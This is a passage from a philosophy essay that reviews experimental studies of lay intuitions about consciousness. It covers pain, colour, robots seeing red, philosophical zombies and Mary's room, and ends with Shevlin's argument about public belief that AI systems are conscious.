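There is good evidence that many people think of pain in this way. Reuter and Sytsma asked people about injured soldiers who feel no pain until a battle is over. About 70% said such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, although most philosophers hold that there is no unfelt pain. In another study, 65% thought somebody could hallucinate a pain. Other researchers have found that the answers depend strongly on context, or have argued that "pain" has several meanings.

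The evidence about color is more mixed. Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols told participants about a human who calls a tomato red and an alien who calls it green. Participants split almost evenly over whether the human or the alien must be wrong. Later studies by Pendaran Roberts and colleagues found more support for the view that colors belong to objects. In one study, 72% of participants favored that view.

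If Sytsma's explanation is right, it supports his case against the obviousness claim, which treats redness and painfulness as qualities of mental states. But people who say that a soldier has a pain without feeling it must distinguish the pain from the feeling, so they may have some concept of how a pain feels, even if they don't use the word "pain" for it.

### How many mental states a test should include

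Wyrwa's objection applies to the whole line of research. Phenomenal consciousness is supposed to be something that many kinds of mental state have in common, so he thinks a test of whether people have the concept must cover all of those kinds. These include perceptions, bodily sensations and emotions, as well as thoughts, mental images and the sense of self. A good test would also include mental states that are not phenomenally conscious. Wyrwa reviewed 16 papers and found that none covered even all the phenomenally conscious kinds.

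Seeing red and feeling pain are also alike in that both happen automatically and provide information that can help a person survive. If people treated the two alike, they might do so for one of these reasons. Wyrwa is therefore right that studying two or three kinds of state can't show that people *have* a general concept of phenomenal consciousness.

Showing that someone lacks a concept takes less evidence than showing that they have it. Wyrwa himself says that a person who calls an apple a mammal clearly lacks the concept of a mammal. By the same reasoning, if people who had the concept of phenomenal consciousness would treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, then finding that lay people don't would be evidence that they lack the concept, even if the researchers left out many other states.

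Wyrwa answers that there are no equally clear examples of phenomenally conscious states. Researchers still disagree about whether all perception is phenomenally conscious, so someone who says that Jimmy sees red may not be attributing any experience to him. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend largely on the same uncertainty about "see" as the ambiguity objection. Testing more kinds of mental state would not remove that uncertainty unless researchers also found better ways to describe them.

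In 2017 the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues asked people to rate how capable a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, was of many different mental states. According to Reuter, the answers fell into three groups. One included hunger, pain and fear, another included social emotions such as pride and embarrassment, and the third included seeing, remembering and making choices. This supports Sytsma and Machery, because their result no longer depends on comparing just two states in one simple robot.

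But later studies found that people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with states such as pain. Reuter takes this to suggest that people may recognize the phenomenal side of color when they think about colorful dreams rather than colorful objects. That would help defenders of the obviousness claim who think people need only turn their attention inward. The findings are also compatible with people simply thinking that robots don't dream.

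Chalmers suggested in 2020 that even if lay people have no general concept of phenomenal consciousness, they may have several specific ones, such as one for what pain feels like and another for what it is like to see a color. He argues that a puzzle about consciousness could then still arise for each state separately. Someone might wonder how brain activity can produce the feeling of pain without ever having thought of pain and color as the same kind of thing.

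This is compatible with the robot results, because people with separate concepts don't have to treat red and pain alike. Wyrwa thinks it doesn't save the obviousness claim, which says that people recognize what all experiences have in common. A philosopher could make the weaker claim that how pain feels is obvious to anyone in pain. Lay people's answers about Jimmy don't count against that claim, but the philosopher would need a further argument that seeing red has a quality of the same kind.

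## Whether lay views about minds should constrain theories of consciousness

Most lay people say that a simple robot sees red. Whether this finding should matter to someone building a theory of consciousness depends on what they want to use it for. The finding has at least four possible uses, and Talbot's objection would rule out only some of them even if it were right.

### Four uses of one survey result

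Sytsma and Machery found that lay people say a simple robot sees red but deny that it feels pain, and they used this to test philosophers' claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious. Their 2010 argument depends only on this test, not on whether lay people are right about the robot. Similarly, a teacher can conclude that a sum was hard from the number of pupils who got it wrong. Talbot's objection weakens the argument only if phenomenal consciousness becomes obvious on reflection rather than immediately.

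A much bolder argument would be that, since most people say the robot sees red, it may have visual experience. Sytsma and Machery never argued this way, and the argument works only if people can tell which machines have experiences. Talbot's objection would defeat it, because if quick thinking produces the same answers whether or not the people answering are phenomenally conscious, they can hardly use it to detect phenomenal consciousness in a machine.

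The result might also show what ordinary people mean by "see". Hasty answers are as good as careful ones for this purpose, and possibly better, because people mostly use the word without reflecting. Talbot's objection therefore doesn't apply to this use of the result. Neither does the ambiguity objection, since a study of the word's meaning would aim to find out whether people use "see" to mean "detect".

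The result is a fact about human behavior, and a theory of how people think about minds should explain it. If Talbot is right that the answers come from System 1, that is part of the explanation. Much of the debate since 2018 has been about facts of this kind, although it concerns judgments more closely tied to the hard problem than "the robot sees red."

### Why people think there is a hard problem

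In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers asked why people think that consciousness poses a hard problem, a question he calls the meta-problem. Answering it requires explaining "problem intuitions", his term for people's inclinations to judge that consciousness is hard to explain or cannot be physical. Someone who says "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is expressing such an intuition. Saying this is behavior, and scientists can in principle explain behavior by finding the mechanism that produces it, so the meta-problem should be easier to solve than the hard problem.

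Illusionists, who think that phenomenal consciousness is a kind of illusion produced by introspection, expect that explaining why people judge that they are conscious will also do away with the hard problem. If some brain mechanism would make people think their experiences were nonphysical whether or not they were, their thinking so is no reason to believe it. This applies Talbot's principle about evidence to philosophers' judgments. Chalmers takes illusionism seriously but rejects it, because he thinks that explaining why people judge that they are conscious doesn't explain why they are.

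Judgments about robots are marginal to this project, since Chalmers counts the common intuition that robots are not conscious as related to the problem intuitions rather than as a central case. The 2010 result does not surprise him either. In a 1996 book he had observed that ordinary mental words can refer either to what a state does or to how it feels, and that "pain" suggests the feeling more readily than "see" does. This is a version of the ambiguity objection, and it has the merit of predating the experiment. It does not explain why philosophers, who use the same words, were less willing than lay people to say that the robot saw red, though their training may have taught them to think of the feeling first.

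Chalmers assumes that problem intuitions are strong and widely shared, but says experiments could show otherwise. If people who have never read any philosophy have these intuitions, the intuitions probably come from how human minds represent themselves. But if mainly philosophers have them, philosophical arguments and training may be the cause, and nobody could say that the hard problem starts from common sense. Chalmers rightly points out that the intuitions of those who do have them would still need an explanation, but there would be less reason to expect that explanation to reveal much about consciousness.

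### How common problem intuitions are

The philosopher Rodrigo Díaz ran the most direct test. Sytsma and Ozdemir had argued that people who lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness can't find it puzzling. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz set that dispute aside and asked about pain, the experience he thought most likely to trigger problem intuitions.

In Díaz's first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular region of the brain, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a matching story about water and H2O. Philosophers have long used this comparison to bring out the hard problem, because knowing about the brain seems to leave something about pain unexplained, whereas knowing about H2O seems to leave nothing about water unexplained. Most participants disagreed, with 81% accepting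 that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and 79% that the feeling of pain is just that activity. On average, they agreed about as strongly for pain as for water.

A second study with 64 people gave similar figures, even for participants who read no scientific background. But when Díaz told 60 others that the relation between pain and brain activity was controversial, only 47% accepted that the activity fully explains pain, and 57% accepted that pain is just the activity. Among those who disagreed with the second statement, Díaz counted 15 who said that pain is more than brain activity and 15 who said that the science is still at an early stage. Four people were in both groups, though the people sorting the explanations often disagreed about how to classify them.

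The share of people who rejected the reduction of pain to brain activity rose from about a fifth to about half when the story presented the question as open. Perhaps many people have no settled view and are swayed by what they have just read. The phrase "fully explains" is also vague. Someone could accept it because brain activity explains when pain occurs and what kind of pain it is, without having considered why pain feels like anything at all.

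In the last study, 119 people rated several statements for and against such a reduction. 41% leaned toward problem intuitions and 48% leaned away from them. Those who thought the science in the story was good or complete had weaker problem intuitions. Díaz concludes that people's doubts are about the science rather than consciousness, and even that this suggests there is no hard problem. This goes too far, because the influence could run the other way. A person already convinced that pain can't be brain activity will probably think poorly of research that seems to show that it is. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether attention to one's own experience explained the link. But he measured attention with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which have little to do with noticing what a pain is like.

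The study also bears on Talbot's demand for reflective judgments. Participants took a reflection test, and those who scored higher were slightly less inclined toward problem intuitions, though the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, but the result does not support the idea that people discover the hard problem when they reflect.

Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions* (2021) tested an intuition that a well-known argument for the hard problem relies on. A philosophical zombie is a being with the same body, brain and behavior as a human but no conscious experience. According to the argument, such a being is possible if it is conceivable. If it is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee that anyone is conscious, so no physical explanation of consciousness can be complete. In a survey of professional philosophers published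 in 2014, about 60% said that zombies are conceivable and 16% that they are not.

Fischer and Sytsma asked lay people to imagine that scientists scan a person and build an exact physical copy. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate". The table covers the 188 people who accepted that the copy had the same brain and behavior as the original.

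| Share who denied that the copy would… | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| be capable of conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
| have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 40% | 20% |
| be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| be something it would feel like anything to be | 31% | 22% |

All but the last difference were statistically significant. Fischer and Sytsma think that people can't entirely put aside film monsters when they read the word "zombie", even in a story that rules out rotting flesh. They conclude that most lay people cannot conceive of philosophical zombies in the way the argument requires, since only about 15–20% denied that a "duplicate" was conscious.

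Philosophers have good reason to stop using the word in this argument, given its effect. The conclusion about what people can conceive is less secure, because participants said what the copy *would* be like. Someone may expect a perfect copy of a human to be conscious and still see no contradiction in one that isn't, just as most people expect a dropped glass to fall but can conceive of one that floats. The phrase "all is dark inside" may also have misled some readers, since Fischer and Sytsma found in a preliminary study that it can suggest a mind full of gloomy thoughts. An earlier result does support their conclusion. Peressini asked students more plainly whether a person could be physically and behaviorally identical to them but have no inner experience, and only about one in ten thought so.

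Other evidence supports the opposite view. Reuter describes a study by Sytsma and Melissa Snater in which people imagined an exact physical duplicate of themselves. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average rating of only 4.25 to the statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured, and 3.98 to the statement that it would dream. Reuter takes this as fairly strong support for the view that people intuitively separate mind from body. But he notes that the researchers didn't ask about physical traits, so some participants may have doubted that the copying would work.

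The psychologist Iris Berent agrees that people tend to separate mind from body, but attributes this to a psychological bias. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent (2023) used the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers think that Mary learns something new when she first sees red, and some infer that the physical facts leave something out.

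In one of Berent's experiments, 29 people compared two ways Mary might first see a red rose. Either the image flashes by too quickly for her to notice, though it still affects how easily she recognizes the word "rose", or she sees it clearly. Participants thought the conscious experience would change Mary more and would be more likely to show up in her brain. Those who thought it would change her more also tended to be more confident that it would show up in her brain (a correlation of 0.51). Berent argues that people who thought of the experience as nonphysical would not have answered this way.

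A dualist can hold that experience is nonphysical and still expect brain activity to accompany it, so a dualist could expect a scan to show a difference when Mary sees the rose consciously. Berent acknowledges that her predictions about how people would rate Mary's experience go beyond what Chalmers claimed. The experiment does show that lay people think conscious experience leaves a trace in the body.

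Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't “hard”*, argues that people's intuitions cannot be a reliable guide to what consciousness is, because people treat it as separable from the body in the zombie story and as bodily in the Mary story. This argument assumes that people readily accept zombies, which most of Fischer and Sytsma's participants did not. But Díaz's results and the effect of the word "zombie" support the same conclusion, because in both cases changing the wording changed many people's answers, and it could not have changed the nature of consciousness.

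### What variation between people would show

If some people have problem intuitions and others don't, that variation may be evidence against certain theories. Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, notes that the leading explanations of these intuitions appeal to features all human minds share, such as the way introspection hides the workings of the brain. The better such an explanation accounts for people who have the intuitions, the harder it is to explain why others lack them. It seems unlikely that those others perceive or introspect in a radically different way. Irvine therefore looks for causes that vary more easily between people, such as styles of thinking, entrenched values or academic commitments.

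This is awkward for realists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness is real and usually want it to be a main cause of what people say about it. If everyone is conscious but only some people find consciousness puzzling, something else must explain the difference. Irvine admits that this argument is far from decisive. One objection is that people with problem intuitions often keep them for life, whatever arguments they hear, which suggests a deep cause. Irvine answers that values and habits of thought can also be very hard to change.

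A better reply for the realist is that people can feel the same temptation and still give different answers, as they do in the widget puzzle. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who feel that consciousness can't be physical but have been persuaded that it must be. Díaz's surveys record what people concluded, so they can't show how many of those who accepted the reduction felt some resistance first.

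Krzysztof Sękowski and Wiktor Rorot, philosophers at the University of Warsaw, doubt that studying problem intuitions can help settle the dispute between realists and illusionists. In *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2021), they argue that philosophers commit themselves to a view of consciousness when they decide what intuitions are.

- If intuitions are ordinary beliefs, they have no special authority. The belief that consciousness is mysterious then needs no more explanation than the belief that the Earth is flat, which is what illusionists think.
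- If intuitions are beliefs that come from mastery of a concept, some further mental process must turn experience into that mastery. This process, rather than consciousness, is then the main cause of the intuitions, which leads to a milder illusionism.
- If intuitions are a distinct kind of state, in which something *seems* true, then having one already involves a phenomenal quality, and realism is built in from the start.

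Talbot's own definition of an intuition, as an experience of something striking a person as true, seems to belong with the last of these.

The argument is strongest against anyone who uses problem intuitions as evidence of what consciousness is. It is weaker against the meta-problem, which requires only that people make certain judgments and that something causes them. A realist and an illusionist can investigate that cause together without agreeing on what an intuition is. The step from ordinary beliefs to illusionism is also too quick, since many ordinary beliefs are true.

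Sękowski and Rorot, one of whom leans toward realism and the other toward illusionism, suggest that researchers first ask lay people from many cultures what consciousness *is*, instead of what makes it hard to explain, and list the features they mention. Researchers would then look for whatever fits most of the list, without assuming that it must be physical. This would give lay views a larger role than the 2010 argument does, because they would help to determine what a theory of consciousness is about. However, as Reuter notes, "consciousness" is hardly an everyday word except in the sense of being awake, and many people might therefore describe something else.

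### Public opinion and conscious machines

None of this work treats lay opinion as evidence of which beings have experiences. Reuter says that these surveys do not aim to support or refute scientific theories of consciousness, and that asking lay people to judge such theories would be futile. He does give lay concepts a role in philosophy, because theories of pain or color start from them and a philosopher who departs from them should justify doing so. If most people think that a soldier can have a pain without feeling it, a philosopher who defines pain as a feeling can't defend that definition just by appealing to common sense.

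The philosopher Henry Shevlin is more willing to let public opinion count. In his essay *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) asks what should happen to the science of consciousness if many people sincerely come to believe that AI systems are conscious. He cites a 2025 report by the Collective Intelligence Project, based on a survey covering more than 70 countries, in which over a third of respondents said they had felt that an AI system truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. In an earlier study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT.

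These figures do not show that most people, or even a third of them, believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking that it has experiences, or have a passing impression that it does without believing it. In the American study, many answers were near the middle of the scale. Shevlin takes these answers to mean that the system may be conscious to some degree, but they could also come from people who did not know.

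Shevlin considers the objection that public opinion is irrelevant to theories of consciousness, just as climatologists would have no reason to revise their theories if most people stopped believing in human-caused climate change. He replies that climatologists can agree on what to measure, while consciousness researchers disagree about what they are trying to explain, and perhaps no experiment could settle whether a machine can be conscious. These researchers also rely on intuitions. Ned Block, for instance, imagined the population of China using radios to imitate a brain, and expected readers to find it absurd that the whole arrangement would be conscious. Future researchers who grow up with AI companions may not share such reactions. Shevlin therefore takes seriously the idea that consciousness is partly a matter of how people interpret and treat a being, rather than a hidden fact about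 it.

If there is a hidden fact, the surveys provide very little evidence about it. Developers have trained chatbots on human language and designed many of them to act like companions, so people would probably be inclined to see minds in them whether or not they had any. By Talbot's principle, that inclination is poor evidence either way. The unreliability of experts' intuitions doesn't make the public's more reliable, and may be a reason to trust neither.

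If consciousness is partly a matter of interpretation, Talbot's principle no longer applies, because public attitudes would help make a being conscious rather than indicate that it is. Researchers would then need to know what people are attributing. For example, they would have to answer the ambiguity objection before counting the answers about Jimmy as support for robot experience.

Shevlin also sees a powerful ethical objection to leaving consciousness entirely to interpretation. When a cook drops a lobster into boiling water, whether it suffers doesn't seem to depend on how people choose to describe it. He prefers a moderate version of the view, in which public attitudes count alongside cognitive science and research on how AI systems work. He does not explain how much weight public attitudes should have when the public and the scientists disagree.
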